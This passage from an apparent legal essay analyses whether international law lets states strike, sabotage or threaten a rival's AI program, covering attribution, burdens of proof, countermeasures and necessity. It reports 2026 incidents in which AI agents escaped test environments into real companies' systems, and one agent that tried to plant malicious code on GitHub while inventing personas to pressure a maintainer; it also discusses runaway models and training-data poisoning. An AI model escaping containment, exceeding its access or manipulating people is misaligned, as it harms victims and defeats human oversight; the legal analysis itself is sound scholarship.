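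A private company's model is much harder to attribute to State B. In the Nicaragua case, the court did not attribute violations of the law of armed conflict by American-funded rebels to the United States, because it had no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations. State B's subsidies and its hope of using the model in its armed forces would therefore not be enough for attribution. If State B instructed the company to send the model into State A's power grid, the operation would be attributable to State B, but the model would not have escaped control.

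A government can also become responsible for an act after it begins. When students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the court treated the seizure as Iran's act only after the country's leaders had approved it and decided to keep the hostages. The same reasoning could apply if State B was able to shut down a runaway model but left it running because it was harming a rival.

State A's two fears therefore require opposite evidence. Proof that State B controls the model would help State A attribute an attack to State B, but would undermine the claim that nobody controls it. The more fully the model has escaped State B's control, the harder it is to argue that State B is attacking anyone.

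State B may still have broken a different rule. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. In 1996 the court confirmed that states must also ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other countries. If State B's government knows that the company cannot contain its model and does nothing, State A could demand that State B act and pay for any harm. But failing to supervise a company is not an armed attack. State A could plead necessity even if no one had done wrong, but that plea cannot excuse force that Article 2(4) forbids.

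### "Unwilling or unable"

Some governments claim a right to strike a nonstate group in another country, without that country's consent, if the group has carried out an armed attack on them and the government there is "unwilling or unable" to deal with it. This doctrine does not require them to attribute the attack to that country. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, finds express or implied versions of the claim in South Africa's action in Zambia in 1980, Israel's in Lebanon in 1981, Turkey's in northern Iraq in the 1990s and the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. Mexico and Brazil are among the states that have objected to the doctrine, and the International Court of Justice has never endorsed it.

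Terranova writes about armed groups that use AI. She expects that many governments, especially in the poorest countries, will be unable to stop AI-enabled attacks from their territory, and she fears that stronger states will use this as a reason to intervene. She would therefore remove "unable" from the "unwilling or unable" test.

The word "unable" is even more of a problem if the threat is the AI itself. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, as Persuasion argues, then every government, including State A's, is unable to control it. The doctrine would then permit a strike on any country where somebody was trying to build it.

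Removing "unable" would create a different problem. Suppose a runaway model in State B was already wrecking State A's power stations, and State B was trying to stop it but failing. Terranova's version would forbid a strike because State B was willing to act. The existing doctrine fits this case better, since the harm has begun and is continuing, and its source is in State B. A lawyer who accepts the doctrine for armed groups could plausibly extend it to the servers running the model, provided that State A had first offered help and sought State B's consent. But the doctrine would not cover an attack on a training run, because State A would have suffered no harm yet.

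### The intrusions of 2026

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into real computer systems several times in 2026. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* (2026) reports that in July an OpenAI test meant to be sealed off from the internet led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations after an outside partner left a test environment connected to the web. Two of the three did not know until Anthropic told them. Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026) instead puts the number in Anthropic's case at four companies. It also reports that OpenAI's targets included government sites and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during experiments.

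These intrusions were far too small to be armed attacks. The agents gained access without permission, but the accounts mention no deaths or wrecked machinery. If one of the victims had been a ministry in State A, the entry would have been unlawful under the African Union's strict view of sovereignty, but only if a state was responsible. Mondaq reports that no human directed the activity, so State A could hardly call it an American operation. It could still complain that the United States had failed to supervise its companies. That complaint would be stronger after the summer of 2026, because Washington could no longer claim not to know that such agents could get out.

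A government was more closely involved in another case. The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, found 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test sessions with American models. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and invented online personas to press the project's maintainer to accept it. If the institute was running the agent, the attempt was arguably Britain's own conduct, even though the government didn't want it. The incident was far too minor to be a use of force, but it suggests that a state could become responsible for a dangerous AI by testing it.

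Commentators also disagree about whether these agents were out of control. The Homeland Security News Wire article, by a scholar of technology law, objects to the word "rogue" and argues that software with a goal and no stated limits will predictably try every route to that goal. On that view the companies were careless, which is a problem for regulators and courts. Mondaq also turns to domestic law, proposing the American rule that makes people liable for abnormally dangerous activities even if they took care. The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who’s to blame?* (2026) agrees that the law can handle many of the agents' mistakes, but expects harder questions once people lose control of the agents they delegate to. OpenAI contained the Hugging Face intrusion and reported it to the FBI. As long as companies and police can handle incidents this way, a foreign government will struggle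 to show that bombing is necessary.

### A danger that every state could invoke

A system that escapes human control would be dangerous whoever built it, so State B could use this argument against State A's models, just as it could use the closing-window argument. If a government believed nobody could control the technology, other governments would expect it to stop its own program first and would doubt its sincerity if it carried on.

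Countries without frontier AI programs could argue more consistently than China or the United States that an existential threat justifies force. Peru would suffer from human extinction as much as either country, and it is not training a rival system. If the argument were correct, Peru could lawfully attack data centers in both countries, or ask an ally to do it. A state has no right of self-defense against a lawful act of self-defense, so neither China nor the United States could lawfully use force to stop the attack.

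Limiting the argument to a particular system that was about to escape would avoid some of these problems. A government with strong evidence of an imminent escape might act regardless of the law. Asking other states to excuse a single emergency would damage the Charter less than claiming a general right. The West African interventions in Liberia and Sierra Leone in the 1990s provide some precedent. Shany and Cohen cite them as examples of force with a doubtful legal basis that the Security Council approved afterwards.

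## What evidence must the attacking state have?

A government that bombs a foreign data center to avert an emergency will have to persuade others that the emergency was real. The UN Charter does not specify how much evidence the government needs. Lawyers therefore rely mainly on a few International Court of Justice judgments to determine which side must prove its case (the burden of proof) and how convincing the evidence has to be (the standard of proof). All of these judgments concerned attacks that a state said had already happened.

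### The missile and the mine

The court examined evidence most closely in Oil Platforms. During the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, both countries attacked shipping in the Persian Gulf. In October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag, and three days later the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms. In April 1988 an American warship, the Samuel B. Roberts, struck a mine, and the United States attacked more platforms. Iran denied responsibility for the missile and the mine and suggested that Iraq might have been responsible.

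The International Court of Justice placed the burden of proof on the United States because it was the state claiming self-defense. The American claim would fail if the evidence did not establish that Iran had fired the missile, so the judges did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to have fired it.

The American evidence about the missile was weak. The judges found the satellite pictures of the supposed launch area too unclear. A Kuwaiti officer had seen a missile fly overhead, but not its launch or impact, and he gave his statement ten years later. The United States also cited shipping organizations and a defense journal that blamed Iran. Citing the Nicaragua case, the judges cautioned that many reports may all come from a single source, in which case they are worth no more as evidence than that source.

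The evidence about the mine was much stronger. Searchers found other mines nearby whose serial numbers matched those of mines aboard the Iran Ajr, an Iranian vessel that American forces had boarded and accused of laying mines. The court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since Iraq was laying mines in the Gulf too.

In *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, Higgins (2003) complained that her colleagues never said what standard of proof the United States had failed to meet. She considered the evidence about the mine weighty "on any test", but the court gave it one paragraph, after fifteen on the missile. The only general principle she found in earlier cases was that a graver accusation requires more confidence in the evidence.

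The two other leading cases do not settle the standard either. In the Nicaragua case, the court asked for "convincing evidence". It accepted that arms had reached El Salvador's rebels from Nicaragua until early 1981, but found the evidence of later deliveries insufficient. In Armed Activities, the court found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government had taken part in the rebel attacks on Uganda. It preferred accounts given at the time by people with direct knowledge and was wary of material from a single source or prepared specially for the case, so a typical intelligence dossier would do badly.

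Green's *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* concludes that a standard was beginning to emerge from *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms*, but that *Armed Activities* made the position unclear again. Bills's thesis on the court's practice finds that the court adapts the standard to the case, asking for "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" evidence for grave allegations and "sufficient" evidence for others.

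Several scholars would require "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard American civil courts use for some serious claims. It is stricter than a probability slightly above one half, but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American international lawyer, argued for it after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A probability slightly above one half seems too low to justify killing people, but proof beyond reasonable doubt is too much to expect from a state that cannot search its opponent's territory. Governments sometimes use similar language. In October 2001, NATO's secretary general called the evidence against al-Qaeda "clear and compelling".

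The American attack on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998 shows why the standard of proof matters. The United States said that a soil sample from the site contained an ingredient of nerve gas, but it never published convincing proof and opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation. Like a data center, the factory had obvious civilian uses. Still, no international court has expressly adopted the "clear and convincing" standard for self-defense, and a government that expects an attack may reply that clear proof will arrive too late.

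### Deciding before the facts are known

Judges review an attack after years of argument, but a government has to decide whether to attack based on what it knows at the time. When Britain published its case against Osama bin Laden in October 2001, it said the document was not meant to support a prosecution. The second Tallinn Manual's test is whether the decision to use force was reasonable given the information available at the time.

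The evidence must meet an objective test. In Oil Platforms, the United States asked for "a measure of discretion" for decisions taken in good faith to protect its security. The court replied that the requirement of necessity in self-defense is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for such discretion. Daniel Bethlehem's principles loosen the idea of imminence, but even they require "a reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is coming (quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *The rights and wrongs of self-defence*).

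Lawyers disagree about whether State A has broken the law if its belief was reasonable but wrong. On the stricter view it has, because Article 51 requires an armed attack, not just a belief in one. CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, from the NATO-accredited center in Tallinn, notes that a mistaken act may still be an unlawful use of force. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) supports the stricter view with the Dogger Bank incident of 1904, in which a Russian fleet fired on British trawlers that it mistook for Japanese torpedo boats. A commission of inquiry found the firing unjustified even though, according to the law review, the commander had not been negligent. But the incident happened four decades before the Charter, when states were much freer to use force.

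The more lenient view draws on a later case, in which the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Inquiries by the US Navy and the International Civil Aviation Organization attributed this to a reasonable mistake, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Legal Issues*. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and Britain, France, Brazil and several other governments seemed to agree. The United States later paid the victims' families without admitting liability. Marko Milanovic, who has studied the question most fully, tentatively accepts that an honest and reasonable mistake can excuse a state that must react on the spot.

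State A could hardly use that excuse. The crew of the Vincennes had minutes to identify an approaching aircraft, while the planners of an attack on a data center would have weeks or months to check their information. The excuse would also be limited to mistakes of fact. If State A correctly understood what State B was doing but wrongly thought that a training run counted as an armed attack, it would have made a mistake of law.

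Michael Schmitt would nevertheless give a threatened state some benefit of the doubt. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), he argues that if nobody can be sure whether Iran's leaders meant their threats to destroy Israel, the side that made the threats should bear the risk of error. He adds that a state deserves more leeway when being wrong could end its existence. His first argument does not help State A, because State B has threatened nobody. The second would help, but it conflicts with the principle Higgins described. Schmitt's argument would require less evidence for a claim that a rival is about to destroy one's country, because the danger is so grave, while Higgins's principle would require more, because the accusation is so grave. Schmitt himself limits the leeway by requiring far more than speculation about a future attack.

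### Iraq, Syria and Iran

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Much of the evidence for mobile biological laboratories came from one defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had not been able to interview. Other agencies believed Iraq's aluminum tubes were meant for uranium centrifuges, but experts at the US Department of Energy doubted it. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that documents about a supposed uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic, and that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later and found no stockpiles. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons.

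The United States and Britain justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly under earlier Security Council resolutions, so it was not a pure test of self-defense. It is still the clearest warning about relying on weak evidence. Several agencies passed on the story of an informant code-named Curveball, and its repetition in official documents and speeches made it look better supported than it was. The International Court of Justice had warned in 1986 that widespread reports of a fact may all come from a single source. Inspectors were also in Iraq and could have continued checking.

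The intelligence on Al Kibar, the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, was much better and included photographs from inside the building. American agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but only low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. President George W. Bush later wrote that this was why he had declined to bomb it. The IAEA received the intelligence only in 2008, but its inspectors still found particles of processed uranium at the cleared site, which supported its later finding that the building was very likely a reactor. Israel had been right about the building, but that did not show what Syria would have done with it, let alone that Syria planned to attack.

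Other governments had years of measurements of Iran's nuclear program. In May 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. It also reported serious gaps in Iran's cooperation, but no credible indication of an ongoing undeclared weapons program. On June 12 its board declared that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Schmitt notes that Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon, while warning that its stockpile was unprecedented for a country without one.

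Schmitt gives considerable weight to the IAEA's inability to rule out a weapon. Iran had promised to cooperate with inspectors, so it deserved some of the blame for the uncertainty. But the board's finding was about what the agency did not know, and under Oil Platforms Israel had to prove its case. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which concerned mines in Albanian waters, the court did let a victim rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when another state's control of its territory made direct proof impossible. Even then, the evidence had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

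### What State A would have to prove

Under the last-chance reading of self-defense, which favors State A most, it would have to establish five things about State B's model.

| What State A must show | Evidence that might show it | What could be wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| The project exists | Satellite images, electricity use, chip purchases, job advertisements | The same building may be serving ordinary customers |
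| The model can do grave harm, or soon will | Leaked evaluations, stolen weights, engineers' accounts | The tests may overstate or understate what the model does in practice |
| State B intends to attack, or is losing control of the model | Intercepted orders and war plans; for loss of control, incident reports and failed safety tests | Armies plan for wars they never start, and a test may be unlike real use |
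| State A must act now | Training schedules, deployment orders, plans to copy the weights elsewhere | Projects run late, and a source may not know the final decision |
| Nothing short of force would work | Rejected complaints and offers of inspection, tests of State A's own defenses | State A may have made offers that it knew State B would refuse |

Most evidence that is easy to collect concerns the first row. Satellites can show how large a data center is but not what its owners intend. In Engelsberg Ideas, Suzanne Raine writes that proof of an imminent attack will almost always come from secret intelligence about intentions, which is usually fragmentary. She also objects that relying on it means treating the future as fixed, when the other side may still change its mind.

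The uncertainties also compound. If State A is 80 percent sure of each of the five points, and the points are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent (0.8⁵). At 90 percent each, it is about 59 percent. In reality the points are connected, and an intercepted order to black out State A's power grid next Tuesday would support several of them at once. Without evidence of that kind, the case for each point may be fairly persuasive even though the five are probably not all true.

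State A might ask its own AI systems to assess the evidence. Roscini (2026) explains in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* that predictive systems look for patterns in historical data and estimate the probability of future events. Such a system could learn from past troop movements, but it would have no earlier attack by a superintelligent model to learn from. Roscini also thinks that anticipatory self-defense, if lawful at all, requires an attack that is unavoidable and leaves no time for alternatives. A probability score would not establish either condition.

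### Why a model is harder to measure than uranium

Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. This threshold has a basis in physics and applies to every country, though it does not show what a government intends.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used in training. An outsider can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of their capacity in use and the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform a million billion operations a second, running at 40 percent of capacity for 100 days, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Electricity use is a rough guide to the number of chips, but a much poorer one to how efficiently they run, or whether they are training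 a new model or answering customers' questions.

Even an exact figure for the computation used in training would not show what a model can do, because better data and algorithms let a company achieve the same result with less computation. In its technical report on V3, a model released in December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a training run on about 2,000 chips, far fewer than many American observers had assumed a model of that quality would need.

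Leaked test results would be more direct evidence, but a score depends on the questions and on the tools and time the model is given. A model may do badly because its testers used it poorly, or well because the answers were in its training data. The company also has reasons to exaggerate its progress to investors and to play down dangers to regulators. State A could learn most by stealing the weights and running the model itself, but State A would then have the model too, which would weaken its claim that State B was about to dominate it.

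A large stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent raises suspicion of a weapons program because it has few civilian uses, while an AI model that writes excellent software has many and so does not raise the same suspicion.

### Reporting to the Security Council

Article 51 requires a state to report acts of self-defense, but not to attach its evidence. In the Nicaragua case, the court said that a failure to report may suggest that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defense. The duty is awkward for a state that carries out covert sabotage, because a report would reveal that it was responsible.

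A court can also hold a state to a case that the state made in haste when it reported to the Council. Four days after the mine damaged the Samuel B. Roberts, the United States told the Council that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had recently manufactured the mines in the area. Fifteen years later, the court did not find the evidence conclusive as to who had laid the mine that damaged the ship. Higgins objected that the court had in effect judged the United States only on the self-defense claim it had reported to the Council, even though the United States' main argument in court was based on a treaty with Iran.

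Secrecy makes it harder for the attacking state to support its claim. When the United States withdrew from the Nicaragua case in 1985, it said much of its evidence was too sensitive to show to a court that included two judges from Warsaw Pact countries. American and British government lawyers have since said that a state need not publish its evidence before blaming another for a cyberattack. Even if they are right, other governments do not have to believe an accusation they cannot check. Governments have tried partial solutions. For example, the United States briefed its NATO allies privately in 2001 and released photographs of Al Kibar seven months after the strike.

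For State A, disclosure would be riskier still. Perhaps only a few dozen people have seen the results of the model's most sensitive tests, so publishing them could expose State A's source. If the results describe how the model broke into a power grid, they could also teach others to do it. Disclosure before a strike would give State B time to copy the model's weights to other sites. But if State A waits until after a missile strike, the strike may have destroyed the training records and test results that could confirm its claims.

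The case for sharing the evidence with State B early and privately is much stronger if State A fears that the model will escape. State B's government would be among the first victims, and it could shut the model down within minutes if the evidence convinced it. If State A withheld the evidence and bombed the data center, it would struggle to show that it had no peaceful alternative.

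## Can countermeasures or necessity excuse sabotage?

State A may decide that it could never prove an imminent attack, and plan sabotage instead of a missile strike. Sabotage that falls short of force can still break the rules on intervention or sovereignty, so State A would need one of two excuses in the International Law Commission's articles, countermeasures or necessity. It could also limit itself to retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts, which need no excuse.

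### What a countermeasure requires

A leading case on countermeasures arose in 1978, when France stopped the American airline Pan Am from moving passengers to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris. The United States thought this broke an aviation agreement and moved to halt some Air France flights to Los Angeles. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024) quotes the arbitrators' ruling that a state may respond to a breach in this way, within the limits that the law sets on armed force.

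A lawful countermeasure must respond to an earlier wrong by the state it targets. The International Law Commission (2001) warned that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril". If it wrongly believes that the other state has broken a rule, its response is itself unlawful. According to Cyber Law Toolkit's *Countermeasures*, an entry in a public database of government positions, Austria said in 2024 that no state can justify planting "logic bombs" in foreign networks before the other side has done anything unlawful. MAIM would probably require such preparation, because a government that wants to halt a training run at short notice needs access to the data center beforehand.

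A countermeasure must aim to make the wrongdoer stop and repair the harm, so State A may not use one to punish State B or keep it weak. State A must end the measure once State B complies, and should as far as possible choose one it can reverse. Under Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the measure must also be "commensurate with the injury suffered". When Hungary broke a treaty with Czechoslovakia by abandoning its share of a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river, which the International Court of Justice found disproportionate.

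Before acting, State A must call on State B to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. It may skip the announcement and the offer if it must act urgently to preserve its rights. It may never use force or violate fundamental human rights. France applies the ban on force even when the original wrong was a cyber operation that amounted to force, unless the victim can claim self-defense.

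A countermeasure also excuses only breaches of duties owed to the state that acted wrongfully. Suppose State A responds to State B's wrongdoing with malware against State B's data center, and the malware shuts down a bank in State C that rents computing power there. State C has no legal claim if the shutdown is a side effect that breaches no duty State A owes it, but if State A has breached such a duty, State B's misconduct does not excuse the breach.

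### Has State B broken any duty?

State A's hardest task is to name the rule that State B has broken. Without a treaty on AI capabilities, that rule would have to come from more general law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) argues that states are already obliged to regulate AI. It relies on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm, and on the right to life, which it reads as requiring governments to protect people from such dangers. It concludes that states must act to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is.

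The legal basis for this duty is uncertain. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, and the International Court of Justice has never held that the principle binds states generally. The right to life is better established, but China has not ratified the main treaty that protects it, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

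Even if the duty exists, it only requires State B to regulate. State B could comply by licensing its company, testing the model and requiring safeguards, and then let the training run continue. State A could complain only that these rules were too weak, and its countermeasures would have to aim at stronger ones. Sabotage designed to keep State B permanently behind has a different aim. State A would owe the same duty, so it could hardly demand safeguards that its own companies did not use.

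The duty to prevent cross-border harm has firmer support. In 2001 the Commission also finished articles on hazardous activities, under which governments must assess the risks and warn and consult the countries that might suffer. They cover even a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people describe the danger from AI. But they concern harm that spreads through physical consequences, such as pollution in a river, whereas a runaway model would spread through networks.

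The duty also requires only reasonable care, and a state normally breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event happens. Until then, State A could complain only that State B had failed to assess the risk or give warning. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had not properly assessed the environmental risks of a road along a border river, and it considered declaring the breach a sufficient remedy. Wrecking a data center because State B failed to assess a risk would be very hard to defend as proportionate.

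Governments disagree about whether a duty of care binds them in cyberspace. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 06* treats it as binding, but lists Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Canada among the states that have described it as a voluntary norm. The disagreement affects how governments may respond to intrusions like those of 2026. If an American company's AI agents break into a foreign ministry, the victim state can take countermeasures against the United States for poor supervision only if supervision was a legal duty.

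State A has a much stronger case if State B has already sabotaged State A's models. Denmark has said that a victim need not have suffered harm, so even a failed operation might be enough to justify a countermeasure. But the target of a lawful countermeasure has no right to retaliate. In a series of secret attacks under MAIM, each government would therefore have to show that the other had attacked first.

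### Countermeasures by other states

If State B has a duty to regulate AI for the sake of humanity, it owes that duty to everyone. State A would then share an interest in compliance but would not necessarily be an injured state. The articles clearly give injured states a right to take countermeasures, but Article 54 leaves open whether other states may do so. The International Law Commission called the practice of countermeasures by other states "embryonic".

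Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, revived the question in 2019 by arguing that states not directly injured by a cyber operation should be able to use countermeasures to help the victim. France rejected the idea that year, and Canada said in 2022 that too few states had accepted it. Delerue counts six countries that clearly support some version of it: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. Austria has in mind breaches such as aggression and genocide, and says that cyber activities would rarely qualify. Costa Rica goes further and would also let other states act whenever the victim asks.

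Dias finds that support for such countermeasures has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine but is still insufficient. To make them workable, Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) propose a four-factor test for when states may use them. They base the right on the ban on aggression and on duties of care, so State A would still have to show that State B had broken one of these. An ally's safer option is to help a state that State B has actually injured take its own countermeasures. Dias considers this lawful if the help breaks no other rule.

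### The plea of necessity

A state can plead necessity even if nobody has done anything wrong. This makes the plea attractive to a government that fears a runaway model, because it need not prove that the model's conduct is State B's. It also makes the plea easy to abuse, so Article 25 allows it only if:

- an essential interest of the state faces a grave and imminent peril
- breaking the obligation is the only way to protect that interest
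- the act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community
- the obligation does not itself exclude the plea
- the state has not contributed to the situation

The Danube dispute is the leading case on these conditions. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary suspended its part of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it, saying the dams would ruin wetlands and threaten Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest. But Hungary had repeatedly called the effects uncertain and asked for more studies, and the judges held that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" was not enough.

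In Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros, the International Court of Justice said that a distant peril could count as imminent once it was established that its arrival was no less "certain and inevitable" for being far off. This helps State A, because the Caroline standard would exclude a danger ten years ahead. But State A would need a degree of certainty that few forecasts about AI can offer. It might meet the test if it could prove that superintelligence always escapes control. Druzin and colleagues' argument is far from meeting that test, since they rely on precaution precisely because nobody has established how likely the harm is.

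Hungary also had other options. It could have put gravel into the river to stop the bed from sinking, or purified the river water for Budapest, and the judges considered the higher cost irrelevant. State A would likewise have to explain why it could not negotiate or secure its power grid, even at great expense. Finally, Hungary had helped to create the situation, in part by asking for the work to go faster only months before suspending it. If State A has been racing State B to build the same technology, it may have contributed to its situation too.

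The condition about other states' interests could protect State B's hospitals. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, questions whether this condition is settled customary law, because governments in the older cases rarely weighed the other side's interests. Weighing them might even favor State A if the peril threatened everyone. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes the plea as a breach of a duty owed to a "less imperilled State", but a model that endangered all humanity would hardly put State B in less peril than State A. That shared peril would be a reason for State A to warn State B and work with it to shut the model down.

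The best-known emergency of this kind began in 1967, when the Liberian tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall and spilled oil. After other methods had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil. It gave no legal justification, and neither the owner nor any government protested. The case is a poor precedent for bombing a data center, because the ship was a wreck in international waters and the disaster had already begun.

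Article 26 prevents State A from using any of the articles' excuses for a breach of a peremptory norm, and many lawyers classify the ban on force as one. The second Tallinn Manual left open whether necessity could ever excuse force, and lawyers who think only the core of the ban is peremptory might try to excuse minor uses of force. If they succeeded, governments would gain a third exception to the Charter's ban on force, one that requires neither an armed attack nor a Security Council vote.

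Governments have been more willing to accept necessity for cyber operations below that level. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Plea of necessity* collects their statements. The Netherlands would allow the plea to protect the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system. It says that the damage must be imminent and "objectively verifiable" but need not be physical. Germany accepts that a large-scale loss of function can be a grave peril, and would let a state act before it knows who is behind an operation. Norway says that a victim might disrupt an attack running on infrastructure in a third country, even if this violated that country's sovereignty. Sweden stresses that the plea will rarely be available.

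Lahmann (2023) notes in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* that more states now acknowledge the plea but that doctrinal questions remain unresolved. The examples governments give mostly involve a cyber operation that is already causing trouble or is about to. A model still in training fits these examples badly, but an escaped model that was shutting down State A's power stations would fit them well. If State B could not stop the escaped model, State A might be able to hack into the servers and switch it off without using force.

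### Retorsion

Acts of retorsion include embargoes, limits on diplomatic contact and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. The International Law Commission says that motive is irrelevant as long as the act breaks no obligation to the target. State A may therefore use retorsion openly to slow State B down, even though that aim would make a countermeasure unlawful.

Export controls are the most important example. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and customary law does not oblige a country to sell its technology. In the Nicaragua case, the judges held that an American trade embargo did not breach the customary rule of non-intervention, but did breach a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries.

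For most countries, the relevant treaty today is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which generally bans export restrictions but has an exception for essential security interests. China challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organization was not the place to judge national security issues. If the exception did not apply, State A could not simply call its export ban a countermeasure, because the organization's members have agreed to seek authorization before retaliating.

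Visa bans are legally simpler because governments are generally free to refuse entry to foreigners, so State A could turn away State B's AI researchers. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 17* considers both travel bans and asset freezes as ways for allies to respond to cyber operations, but freezing a state's own assets can breach obligations to that state and may need a legal excuse. State A could also close joint laboratories or stop sharing safety research. If a treaty required this cooperation, State A would have to follow the treaty's rules for ending it.

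Retorsion requires no proof of wrongdoing or advance notice. Norway recommends it to governments that are unsure who attacked them. It may work slowly, and State B may respond by making its own chips. But if State A has not tried retorsion, it will struggle to claim that sabotage was the only way to protect itself.

### The cost of secrecy

The law of countermeasures normally requires a warning, but sabotage usually works best when the target does not expect it. Several governments have argued for exceptions. Britain said in 2018 that it need not always give notice before responding to a covert intrusion, because notice could expose sensitive capabilities. Israel argued in 2020 that an opponent who is warned might block the operation. Norway accepts both reasons, and Costa Rica would drop all the procedural steps if following them would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure. Dias thinks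 the existing rules are flexible enough to allow covert and rapid responses.

These positions may excuse silence before an operation, but silence afterwards can defeat the purpose of a countermeasure, which is to persuade the wrongdoer to comply. If State B thinks its model failed because of a programming error, it has no reason to change its behavior. Secrecy makes more sense when the operation itself ends the wrong, for example by disabling the servers from which State B is attacking. Britain also says that the secrecy must be necessary and proportionate to the original wrong.

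State A must also be able to defend its conduct if State B discovers the sabotage. Canada, Norway and the Czech Republic say that a state need not publish its detailed evidence, but the Cyber Law Toolkit places the burden of proof on the state that takes countermeasures. State A can stay silent, but other governments will then see only an unexplained attack. Claiming a countermeasure means admitting responsibility for the sabotage, and State A will be liable if its accusation turns out to be wrong.

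Secrecy causes similar trouble for the plea of necessity. In the Danube case, the court said a state is not the sole judge of whether it meets the conditions, so it has to let others examine the danger. Hungary also accepted that necessity would not free it from paying compensation. State A could not offer to pay for State B's losses while denying that it had caused them.

### Poisoned data and ruined chips

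In the running example, State B has broken no clear duty, so State A cannot defend poisoning as a countermeasure. State A would also have difficulty pleading necessity, because the danger is uncertain and it has not exhausted other options. Poisoning could qualify as retorsion only if it broke no rule. Corrupted text on State A's own public websites is again the most likely to qualify, though State A's purpose might still make the operation unlawful intervention. A break-in at the company's servers could breach State B's sovereignty, in which case State A would need an excuse.

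Suppose instead that State B has secretly corrupted one of State A's models and refuses to stop. State A now has a wrong to respond to, but poisoning is an awkward response, partly because the company may have to repeat months of training to remove the effects of the corrupted samples. State A could make the damage easier to reverse by keeping a list of the samples and offering to hand it over when State B complies. It would also have to keep the poison away from the hospitals' systems. Poison on public websites is harder to contain, because companies in other countries may copy the same pages, and their governments have done nothing to State A.

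Malware that destroys chips cannot be retorsion, since State A has no right to destroy property in another country. If the damage is serious enough to count as force, as the Tallinn experts thought of Stuxnet, it cannot be a countermeasure either, even if State B sabotaged State A first. Judge Bruno Simma argued in the Oil Platforms case that a state may answer a minor use of force with limited force. The Commission's articles do not allow this, and most governments with published positions on countermeasures rule out force. Necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, so it fails too, unless one takes the disputed view that the peremptory norm against force covers only grave uses.

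If State B's model escaped and began to black out State A's cities, malware that stopped the cooling pumps and made the chips shut down unharmed would be easier to excuse than malware that burned out the chips, because State A could reverse the shutdown within hours. Under the plea of necessity, State A would not have to prove that State B had ordered the blackout. It would still have to show that State B could not or would not switch the model off itself, and that the shutdown did not endanger patients whose hospitals relied on the same machines.

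## Is it lawful to threaten a strike on a rival's AI program?

Article 2(4) forbids threats of force as well as force, so State A could break the law just by announcing that it is prepared to sabotage State B's AI program. MAIM's proponents hope that such a threat would lead State B to drop its bid for superintelligence, so that State A would never have to carry it out.

### The rule on threats

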